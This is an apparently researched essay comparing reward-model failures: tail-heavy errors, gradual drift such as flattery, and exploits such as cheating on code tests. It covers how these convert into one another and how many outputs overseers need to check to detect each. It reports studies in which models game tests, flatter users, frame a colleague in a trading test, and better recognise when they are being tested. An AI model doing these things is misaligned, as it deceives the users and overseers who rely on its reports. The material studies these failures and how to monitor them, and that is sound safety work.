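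Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t³. To isolate the effect of the tail, they also raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but every answer keeps its rank. They then trained a language model on these scores and used a stronger reward model to judge its answers. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties they mostly rose and levelled off. The stronger model is only a proxy for what people want, so the experiment shows better agreement between two scores but not whether people would have preferred the answers.

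### Measuring the tails of reward models

Whether this helps in practice depends on the tails of real reward models. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues found evidence of light tails, but they tested only two open models, which are now old. Their evidence was also less clear outside ordinary text. When one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, its scores were compatible with either light or heavy tails.

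Later work has shown how easily such tests go wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four open language models. The index is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative if the scores have a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

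The scores also lay between 0 and 1 and clustered near 1, which produced apparent tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, values that would indicate a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates at the highest threshold were close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou considers this consistent with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues reported, and notes that their rewards had no upper limit, so this problem did not arise. Zhou's scores came from a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model, so they support that finding only indirectly.

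Samples of ordinary text can't reveal errors on text that no chatbot would ordinarily write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a search for such errors. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model, but first scrambled the correspondence between tokens and words, so that the attacker's sentences reached the reward model as gibberish. They tried two scrambling methods on the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It gave the gibberish average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers written by GPT-5.

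Errors of that size are alarming, but under a KL penalty their effect also depends on how improbable the text is. If gibberish scoring 26 points more than a good answer were as improbable as the best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.26. A KL penalty would strongly discourage that. Developers who train without one, as many now do for reasoning models, don't have that protection.

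Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with a KL penalty. The target reward model's scores kept rising and developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. But the scrambling makes this much easier than it would be for a normal chatbot, because the attacker's sentences easily turn into strings that a chatbot would almost never produce. Current evidence therefore suggests that chat reward models' errors are light-tailed on ordinary text, with very large errors far from it.

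### When error and value are related

Light tails alone don't guarantee that true value will rise. The theorem also requires true value V and error X to be independent, which already rules out harm. Under independence, a higher V can only make a high proxy score U more likely, so selecting for U can't lower average V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. Finding out whether drift does harm therefore requires dropping the independence assumption.

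Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment to treating proxy error as random noise. Some errors appear because something has optimized the proxy. In one of her examples, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with many more lifelike figures than people. In another, an expert can normally tell whether a research proposal is any good, but if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation, the expert's rating may have nothing to do with its quality.

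*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* had already conceded that a plan's true value and the error in judging it aren't independent in real life, partly because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge. This dependence can occasionally help, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is unusually easy to check.

Dependent errors would also explain why optimizing small reward models eventually lowered true quality in experiments from 2023. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors probably aren't independent, and that high-error outputs tend to have features that people dislike. They allowed for other explanations, including heavy tails that their search had missed.

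Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that independence also can't be replaced with the milder assumption that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Let V be standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, let X be normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise let X be 0. The reward is then perfect for the best and worst outputs and noisy for those in the middle.

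An output can then reach a U of 10 by having a V of 10, which is almost impossible, or by having an ordinary V and an error of at least 9. The second is rare but far more likely, so nearly all the top scores go to ordinary outputs. Under strong selection, average V approaches 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach a given U. Either way, average V stops rising, so making the reward more accurate for the best outputs removes the benefit of optimizing it. If the same noise had affected every output, average V would have risen by 1 for every 5 points of U, without limit.

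Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and ask when optimization still helps. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X, and c for their covariance, which is negative if outputs with high error tend to have low value. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of U changes the average V by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

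The denominator is the variance of U, so it is positive, and the sign depends on a + c. Majka and El-Mhamdi require true value to vary more than error (a > b). The covariance c can't fall below −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a > b. So a + c is positive, and optimization keeps raising true value even if error and value are strongly negatively correlated.

The condition may be hard to meet in a good chatbot. If nearly every answer is competent, true value (V) varies little between answers, while length, warmth and confidence can still vary a lot and affect the score. Once error (X) varies more than value, optimization does harm if the correlation between them is negative enough. If X has twice the standard deviation of V, optimization does harm when the correlation is below −0.5.

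Suppose V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.75. Each one-point increase in U now lowers V by 0.25. The table compares a drift of 0.5 nats here with the same drift in the earlier example, where V and X were independent and each had a variance of 1.

| | Independent error | Error opposed to value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
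| Variance of U | 2 | 2 |
| Change in average U | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Change in average X | +0.71 | +1.77 |
| Change in average V | +0.71 | −0.35 |

Both cases are light-tailed drift with no extreme outputs, and an overseer who sees only the proxy reward and the KL divergence can't tell them apart. The whole distribution of scores is the same in both, before and after training. But the outputs improved by 0.71 standard deviations of true value in one case and got worse by 0.35 in the other.

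To distinguish the two cases, someone has to judge V by a standard other than the reward. This would be useful even before training, because the correlation between U and V among the original model's outputs is 0.71 when the error is independent and −0.35 in the harmful case. A reward that bad overall would probably never be used to train a commercial model.

It could more easily be that bad for some prompts. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, for instance, favoured agreeing with a mistaken user on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. If 30% of prompts follow the harmful case and 70% the independent one, the same drift raises average V over all prompts by about 0.39. A developer who checks only overall quality will then see a clear improvement, even though answers to 30% of the prompts have become worse. The share of prompts that follow the harmful case can also change after release.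 *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* notes that outputs with a high spurious reward may be acceptable in the preference data but unacceptable where people use the system.

Dependence makes heavy-tailed errors worse as well. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, strong optimization drives true value to its minimum, whereas independent errors would have left it at its original level. They also found that, for the same threshold on the proxy, expected true value is lower when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a lighter tail is always safer.

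### How much one output can cost

Neither argument shows that drift is generally safer than exploits. Christiano's limit applies to any decision that does at most ρ harm, including an exploit. A coding agent that fakes its test results in an isolated sandbox, where a person reviews the code before anyone runs it, may be in a low-stakes situation, while a chatbot that is only slightly too agreeable may not be if its user is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. The value of ρ depends on what people let the system do and who relies on it.

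The tail theorems have a similar limitation. They guarantee that a small KL divergence can barely change average true value only if V is light-tailed. If a few outputs account for most of the possible harm, as when an agent wipes a database, harm may be heavy-tailed. The construction that Kwa and colleagues used for reward then works for harm too, so average damage can be made arbitrarily large within any KL budget, however small. Keeping the trained model close to the original therefore doesn't prevent such harm. Developers would have to limit what a single output can do, for instance by making an agent ask a person before it deletes anything.

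## The case that each failure can turn into the other

A third view is that developers can't avoid the worse failure by tolerating the other, because each can lead to the other. If a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to flatter users, or a flattering model learns to cheat, a developer who tolerated the first failure ends up with both. Both previous cases treat drift and exploits as alternatives, which would make it reasonable to tolerate the less harmful one.

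Some conversion between the two doesn't make ranking them pointless, though. Suppose an exploit does harm E and a drift does harm D. Let c be the chance that the exploit brings on the drift, and d the chance that the drift brings on the exploit. The expected harm is E + cD starting from the exploit and D + dE starting from the drift, so the exploit is worse if

E(1 − d) > D(1 − c)

If c and d are equal and below 1, this reduces to E > D, the same ranking as without conversion. With E = 10, D = 6 and c = 0.2, the exploit's expected harm is 11.2. The drift's is 8 if d is also 0.2, but 12 if d is 0.6. Conversion therefore reverses the ranking only if it is more likely in one direction, by enough to outweigh the difference in harm. If conversion is nearly certain in both directions, either failure leads to about the same total harm, so the ranking stops mattering.

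### Spread and visibility

Arguments about which failure is safer tend to conflate an error's spread with its visibility. Spread is the share of a model's outputs that contain the error, and visibility is the chance that an overseer who looks at an affected output will recognise it. The usual examples are narrow and obvious, like a deleted test, or broad and subtle, like mild flattery, but some errors are narrow and subtle, and others are broad and obvious.

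| | Easy to recognise in one output | Hard to recognise in one output |
|---|---|---|
| Many outputs | Loud drift: answers grow to more than twice their former length | Quiet drift: a chatbot praises its users slightly more than their work deserves |
| Few outputs | Glaring exploit: o3 copies the reference program's answers and leaves a comment admitting it | Hidden exploit: a model's written reasoning tackles the problem honestly, but the program it submits fools the tests |

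In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with ordinary RLHF, and its average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens. Readers can see padding, just as they could see the goblin metaphors that spread through ChatGPT's answers.

The hidden exploit comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. While the open model Olmo 32B was learning to cheat on programming problems, it often wrote out an attempted real solution and then cheated anyway. This happened more often with a stronger KL penalty. The penalty might therefore keep signs of cheating out of a model's written reasoning, though this comparison covers only two penalty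 strengths.

Whether an exploit is visible also depends on the evaluator. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good answers and 500 exploitative ones, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model barely distinguished the two groups, giving them average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4 scored the text and gave them 0.78 and 0.34. A classifier that used the reward model's internal activations separated them further, with scores of 0.89 and 0.21.

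A failure's spread or visibility can also change during training. The boat's circling, for example, started out rare. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the share of outputs that combined a high reward with signs of exploitation grew to 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for cheating on code. They interpret this as a growing group of bad answers rather than a small shift in every answer.

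The shares alone can't establish that, because a uniform shift also pushes more answers past any fixed line. If 5% of answers start beyond the line, shifting the whole bell curve by 0.71 standard deviations, as in the earlier worked example, puts about 17% beyond it.

The failures also became apparent at different times. With cheating on code, the proxy reward and true performance separated early and abruptly, and true performance fell below its starting level. With sycophancy, the two rose together for much of the training before they separated. A developer who checked halfway through might have caught the cheating but not the sycophancy.

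### From cheating on code to flattery

The most direct evidence that an exploit can produce drift also comes from Beigi and colleagues. They trained a language model, the Hacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrates. A classifier, the Auditor, learned to distinguish those answers from good ones, and the Hacker lost reward when the Auditor rated its answer as probably exploitative. They then trained Hackers on one kind of exploitation and tested them on others.

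A Hacker trained only to game code became more sycophantic, meaning that it more often gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Ordinary RLHF on the sycophancy task itself raised the rate to 72.4%, so training to game code raised it about 60% as much as training on the task directly. Sycophancy rose faster once the Hacker had little left to gain from gaming code.

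This is a large effect, but the training was unusual. Developers don't normally reward a model for evading a detector, and a model trained this way may learn something more general than how to fool one set of tests. The models also had only seven or eight billion parameters. The experiment shows what a determined search for exploits can do to a model, but the spillover from accidental cheating may be smaller.

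The two failures looked less alike inside the reward model than in the Hacker's behaviour. Beigi and colleagues measured how well an Auditor trained on one failure could detect another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other. When one of the failures was gaming code, scores were 0.55 to 0.62.

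An Auditor used to withhold reward during RLHF also reduced a failure it was not trained on. One trained on code lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, while one trained on sycophancy lowered it to 38.4%. An overseer with a good detector for cheating would therefore still need another for sycophancy, even if both failures came from the same training.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

It isn't very surprising that a model trained to satisfy one grader learns to satisfy another. Other experiments test whether cheating spreads to behaviour that no grader rewards, such as deceiving or harming people in unrelated tasks. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.

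In 2025, Taylor and colleagues created School of Reward Hacks, a dataset for such tests. In each example, an assistant games the stated criterion of a low-stakes task, so the hacks are nearly harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on these examples and then asked it unrelated questions. The trained model gave misaligned answers about as often as the untrained model, which did so 7% of the time.

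That null result needs a large qualification because the training prompt told the model that its only goal was to satisfy the grading script. Gaming the criterion was therefore a way of following instructions, and researchers use such prompts to stop bad behaviour from spreading. The result also depended on the rest of the training data, and misalignment increased with some mixtures.

Golechha and colleagues ran a more realistic test, reproducing an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models and tools. They used reinforcement learning to train Olmo 7B and 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B on programming problems where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most of the KL penalty strengths tested.

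In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

To see whether the cheating had spread, they averaged the rates of misaligned behaviour on six tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for a regulatory violation to expand its own role. The table gives results for some of the models that learned to cheat. The runs with prompts are among those with the most flagrant misbehaviour, so they aren't typical.

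| Model | Source of the loopholes | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

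To get a baseline for these rates, the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes closed. In the version with prompts, most models that had cheated did worse than this baseline on two of the tests, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed from it. In the version with documents, Olmo 32B was significantly worse than its baseline. The first Olmo 7B run had the highest average in the document version, but the comparison was less clear because its baseline had also moved slightly towards misalignment.

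In a third version, which the researchers ran by accident, the models got both the documents and the prompt. Three models became significantly more misaligned on these tests, while GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned even though its training had taught it to cheat.

Framing a colleague accounts for about five-sixths of the highest score in the table. The same model mostly behaved well on the other tests, so "broad" misalignment may be too strong a term even for the worst run. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the cheating was consistent but the wider misalignment was not.

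Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail, and ran the training five times in each condition. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat.

When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts, so this protection may not be reliable.

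Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how misaligned it would become after learning to cheat. These results come from one model and one set of problems.

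Of these experiments, only the increase in sycophancy after training on code comes close to showing an exploit turning into diffuse drift, which the third view depends on. Framing a colleague is a flagrant act in a rare situation. A coding model that would do this has carried its bad behaviour into a new setting, but an overseer reading its everyday answers might find them unchanged.

### From flattery to cheating

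Evidence in the other direction is thinner and very recent. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker on sycophancy alone, its rate of gaming the coding task rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. Ordinary RLHF on the coding task raised the rate to 61.3%, so the increase from sycophancy training was about 40% as large. The earlier caution applies here too, since this Hacker was also trained to evade a detector.

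More ordinary training in flattery had much less effect on other behaviour. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS and Qwen models on sycophantic answers, then tested them for truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, willingness to deceive and alignment with human values on open-ended questions. Measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points.

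The two results are compatible, because Baek and colleagues did not test whether their models would cheat on coding tests. A model trained to flatter might cheat on them without becoming deceptive or dangerous in general. Baek and colleagues also trained their models to imitate examples of flattery, whereas the Hacker had to discover what its reward model overrated. Searching for a grader's weaknesses may be the habit that carries over to code, and a model can copy flattering answers without learning it.

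The sycophantic models became better at telling prompts written in the style of an AI researcher from those in the style of an ordinary user, significantly so in three of the four models. A model that recognises tests could behave better during them, which would make any failure harder to find. Baek and colleagues found no matching rise in misbehaviour, so the danger is hypothetical for these models.

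### What correction leaves behind

A developer's attempt to remove a failure can also turn it into one that is harder to detect. Penalizing visible cheating can leave less visible cheating behind, and correcting a broad failure can likewise leave part of it hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* when they tested several common remedies for emergent misalignment. The remedies mostly removed the bad behaviour from standard tests, but some of it remained in narrower circumstances that those tests didn't cover. The remedies usually made it rarer there too, but a developer who saw only the standard results would think the problem was solved.

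In other cases a remedy for exploits makes flattery worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by giving the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. These methods are cheap because they need no human labels. The researchers deliberately gave open models one of several failures, then tried seven of the methods in 602 runs.

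Reward hacking declined in 63% of the runs on models that had it, but sycophancy declined in only 25%. One method lowered reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points on average and raised sycophancy by 18.8. Africa and Mani suggest that hacks are brittle and vary from task to task, so requiring consistency tends to remove them. Flattery takes much the same form across tasks, and a model can be consistent in agreeing with whoever is talking to it.

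Each model had only one of the failures, so no run shows reward hacking turning into sycophancy. The danger is that a developer whose model has both will fix the reward hacking and strengthen the sycophancy. This trade-off isn't inevitable. In Llama models already trained as chat assistants, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero. A simpler method, training a model on its own single most likely answers, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points without increasing sycophancy. In a few runs with larger models, the consistency methods made reward hacking worse, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of commercial systems.

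### A rule or a possibility

If one failure normally brought on others, new failures should be easy to find after training a model on flawed data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for them systematically in *Alignment Forecasting*, training 17 models on 32 datasets and checking for 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and reward hacking. They counted a failure as new if it rose significantly and by more than harmless training would normally raise it.

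In the held-out test portion of the collection, which covered the five most capable models, this happened in only about 22% of 426 combinations. Harmless datasets lower that figure and datasets that teach the failure being tested raise it, so it doesn't cleanly measure how often one failure turns into the other. The models also learned from examples rather than from a reward, and their answers to the multiple-choice test questions may not predict what they would do in use.

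Still, a rate of 22% fits the mixed results elsewhere. Cheating spread in Llama 3.3 70B and in some Olmo runs, but not in GPT-OSS 120B. Flattery spread to code in a model trained to hunt for exploits, but it hardly affected general misalignment in models that only imitated it. Each failure can turn into the other, but these experiments don't show that it reliably does.

They also don't show the imbalance between the two directions that would overturn a ranking. In the one experiment that measured both, gaming code raised sycophancy by 22.5 percentage points, and training on sycophancy raised gaming by 24.1. Those increases aren't the chances c and d in the earlier formula, which nobody has estimated for a commercial system. But if c and d are about as similar as the increases, whichever failure was more harmful by itself remains more harmful after accounting for conversion.

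Some training data seems more likely than other data to spread a failure. Chen and colleagues had an AI system rate how coherently each dataset pushed a model towards each failure. Each dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after training. A few scattered bad examples may therefore matter less than a consistent pattern that a model can adopt as a general way of behaving.

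Forecasts for individual cases are much less reliable. On a test set where half the cases produced a new failure, a forecaster built on these ratings was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two frontier models that made predictions after reading a sample of the data, were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. A developer who finds one failure therefore still has to test the trained model for the other.

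## How many outputs an overseer must check to find each failure

An overseer often has to check far more outputs to find a rare exploit than to detect a small drift, according to sample-size formulas for the two failures. Drift is present in any sample the overseer takes, but a rare exploit may not be. The case for exploits as the safer failure rested on the assumption that drift escapes notice while a single exploit is proof enough, but an overseer still has to find that exploit.

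### Waiting for one exploit

Suppose an exploit appears in a fraction p of outputs, and anyone who reads one recognises it. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). An overseer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs this to fall to 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05,

n ≈ 3/p

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, an overseer needs to check about 30,000 outputs if it occurs in one in ten thousand, and 3 million if it occurs in one in a million. Reading 3 million outputs at one a minute would take a person about 25 working years. At the 1 to 2% rate that METR found for o3, 150 to 300 attempts are enough.

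Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n operations may still occur at a rate of up to 3/n, at 95% confidence. Likewise, a developer who has read 3,000 harmless outputs can't rule out an exploit that occurs in one output in a thousand.

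Developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, an exploit that appears in one in a million outputs would occur a thousand times daily, but a test of 3,000 queries would have a 0.3% chance of containing it.

The formula can also underestimate the count. It assumes that the sample resembles real use, so if an exploit arises only in a kind of task that the sample leaves out, checking more outputs won't reveal it. And if a reader recognises the exploit only a fraction v of the time, the count rises to 3/(pv). An exploit that occurs in one output in ten thousand, and that readers recognise one time in ten, takes 300,000 outputs to find.

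Software can do some of the reading. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that reward-hacked answers were statistical outliers in the internal representation of a reward model they designed. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be that unusual. Among 30,000 outputs, such a filter would wrongly flag about 300, so a person looking for roughly three exploits would have about a hundredth as much to read, provided that the exploits really are outliers.

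A developer can also forecast a rare behaviour before it occurs. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test query, the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output, even if that output never appeared during the test. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten largest, on a transformed scale, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, but a clean test result gives even less information about rare cases. The method requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, whereas a person reading outputs can notice a deleted test without having looked for one.

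Another shortcut is to train a model to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of doing this, partly by how many model runs they need. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains on those examples. The baseline reduces the number of runs needed for further examples, but finding the first ones takes as many runs as ordinary sampling.

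### Measuring a small shift

To detect drift, an overseer scores n outputs from the old version and n from the new one for some trait, such as flattery, and compares the averages. Let δ be the true difference, measured in standard deviations of the trait across outputs. Each average has a standard error of about 1/√n, so their difference has a standard error of about √(2/n).

The overseer wants few false alarms and few misses. Counting a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors keeps false alarms to 5%. To detect a real drift 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because an estimate falls further than that below the truth only 20% of the time. So δ must be at least 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives

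n ≈ 15.7/δ²

outputs from each version. A drift of 0.1 takes 1,570, and a drift of 0.02 takes about 39,000. Halving the drift quadruples the sample. The drift of 0.71 in the earlier worked example takes only 32 outputs from each version.

If a trait is one that an answer either has or lacks, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points when half of all answers have it and about 2 points when 5% do. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit for biases that models act on but don't mention, found shifts averaging 3.4 points. Detecting them took 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each concept tested.

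The formula treats every output as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error on a reading test where many questions share a passage and found it was three times the naive figure, so the same precision takes nine times as many questions. Miller also recommends putting the same questions to both models, which reduces the number needed. If the two versions' scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the sample, to about 785 for a drift of 0.1.

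Kaplan tried this kind of measurement on two small open models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), using a third model to label their replies. Kaplan first compared each model with itself to check that the test reported no drift where there was none. With a few hundred replies per model, the test could detect shifts of 3 to 11 percentage points in how often a model turned down extra resources or accepted human oversight. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2 to 16% from the labelling, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better labelling model would have.

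If the old version already misbehaves occasionally, one bad output from the new version doesn't show that the update made misbehavior more common, so the overseer has to compare rates. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Seeing a first example at a rate of 0.9% would take only about 330.

### Watching a thousand traits

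An overseer might not know which trait will drift. Testing 1,000 traits at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so the overseer tests each trait at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 tests at or below 5%.

This costs surprisingly little. The stricter level raises the bar from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06, and the sample grows by

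(4.06 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1

The normal curve falls off so steeply that raising the detection threshold modestly makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. Detecting a drift of 0.1 now takes about 4,800 outputs from each version, and detecting a drift of 0.02 takes about 120,000. Testing a million traits would take only about five times the original sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, shows the same effect. With a sample of 100, correcting for every pairwise comparison among 37 models raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times the sample.

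The same outputs can be used to test every trait, though each one must be scored 1,000 times. Combining the traits into one overall score would save that effort, but it makes a drift confined to one trait harder to detect. Suppose one of seven independent, equally variable traits drifts and the developer tracks their average. The drift shrinks to a seventh of its size while the noise shrinks only by the square root of seven, so detecting it takes seven times as many outputs as testing that trait alone. Testing all seven traits separately, with a Bonferroni correction, takes only 1.6 times as many. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven traits didn't move, even though the model had become clearly more self-interested.

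### Unmeasured traits and biased raters

The correction works only for traits on the list, however large the sample, and OpenAI's checks before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not prevent the release of a flattering model. But adding traits takes little extra checking, so an overseer can include unlikely ones.

The overseer also has to test the model in the right setting. Kaplan trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it declined extra resources almost as often as a version trained only on correct advice, and the difference of 1.2 percentage points could have been noise. With reasoning switched off, it declined them 30 points less often. No practical number of extra answers with reasoning on would have revealed a shift that large. Kaplan induced this drift with bad examples, not a flawed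 reward, but an overseer who tests only the default setting could miss drift from either cause.

Drift is even harder to detect when the rater favors it. Miao and colleagues note that reward models tend to score longer answers higher even when the extra length doesn't help. If such a model judges whether an update improved a chatbot, it will count padding as an improvement.

In the earlier example of harmful drift, reward error rose at the expense of true value. The proxy reward rose by one of its own standard deviations, so 16 outputs from each version would be enough to show an "improvement" with 80% power. True value fell by 0.35 standard deviations, which would take about 126 outputs to detect if someone could measure it directly. An overseer who relies on the proxy would therefore need fewer outputs to reach the wrong conclusion than one who could measure true value would need to reach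 the right one, and collecting more data would only make the error look more certain.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly don't matter for detecting drift, because constant biases cancel when the same judge rates both versions, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spots. This is right for a judge who rates every answer half a point too high. But a judge who adds half a point for praise will give that bonus more often to the version that praises more, so the bias doesn't cancel even though it stays constant. The ratings will still change, but the drift will look like an improvement, and few developers investigate an update because its ratings rose.

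### Ten small steps

Drift in the earlier example of ten increasingly flattering releases is harder to detect if each step is 0.02 standard deviations instead of 0.1. The developer scores 1,570 outputs from every version, enough to detect a drift of 0.1, and again compares each release only with its predecessor. The standard error of each comparison is 0.036, so a step of 0.02 is only 0.56 standard errors. The chance that a comparison exceeds 1.96 standard errors and raises an alarm is about 9%, compared with 5% when there is no drift. Ten comparisons produce 0.87 alarms on average, against 0.5 for a model that never changed, and a developer could easily dismiss an occasional alarm as noise.

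A test comparing the tenth release with the original, however, finds the drift more than 99.9% of the time, because the total drift is 0.2, or 5.6 standard errors. This comparison needs only the data that the developer already had and was discarding after each release. The ten measured steps add up to exactly the tenth average minus the original one, because every average in between is added once and subtracted once.

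Testing every release against the original gives an earlier warning. By the fifth release, the total drift has reached 0.1, which the test detects 80% of the time. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, but with a Bonferroni correction, the last test would still detect the drift 99.7% of the time.

Comparing consecutive versions is a common and sensible way to find which update changed something. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends measuring the share of requests for which consecutive versions do something different, such as refusing instead of answering. It also recommends keeping a permanent set of test requests, which would make it easy to compare any version with the original version. But its measure can't detect a change in what an answer contains, so a chatbot whose answers all became a little more flattering would score zero.

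Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score them later. Saved replies also let a developer measure traits that nobody thought to check at the time. For example, a developer who first thinks to measure flattery after the tenth release can use them to score every earlier release.

### What factories learned about slow shifts

Manufacturers had the same problem with machines that slowly went out of adjustment. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart proposed a chart on which an inspector plots the average of each new sample, such as the average thickness of a few parts. If a point lies more than three standard deviations from the target, the inspector looks for a cause. When nothing is wrong, a point falls that far from the target about once in 370 samples.

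A Shewhart chart judges each point by itself, so it catches large jumps and is slow to catch small, lasting shifts. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954, carries evidence forward from one sample to the next. To watch for an increase, the inspector keeps a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is how far the latest sample lies above the target, measured in standard deviations of the sample averages. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the inspector wants to detect. If there is no shift, subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero. If there is a lasting shift larger than k, the total climbs until it passes a limit h and triggers the alarm. A second total is used to detect decreases.

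*What are Control Charts?*, from the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, compares the two charts by the average number of samples each needs to detect a shift. The CUSUM charts use k = 0.5.

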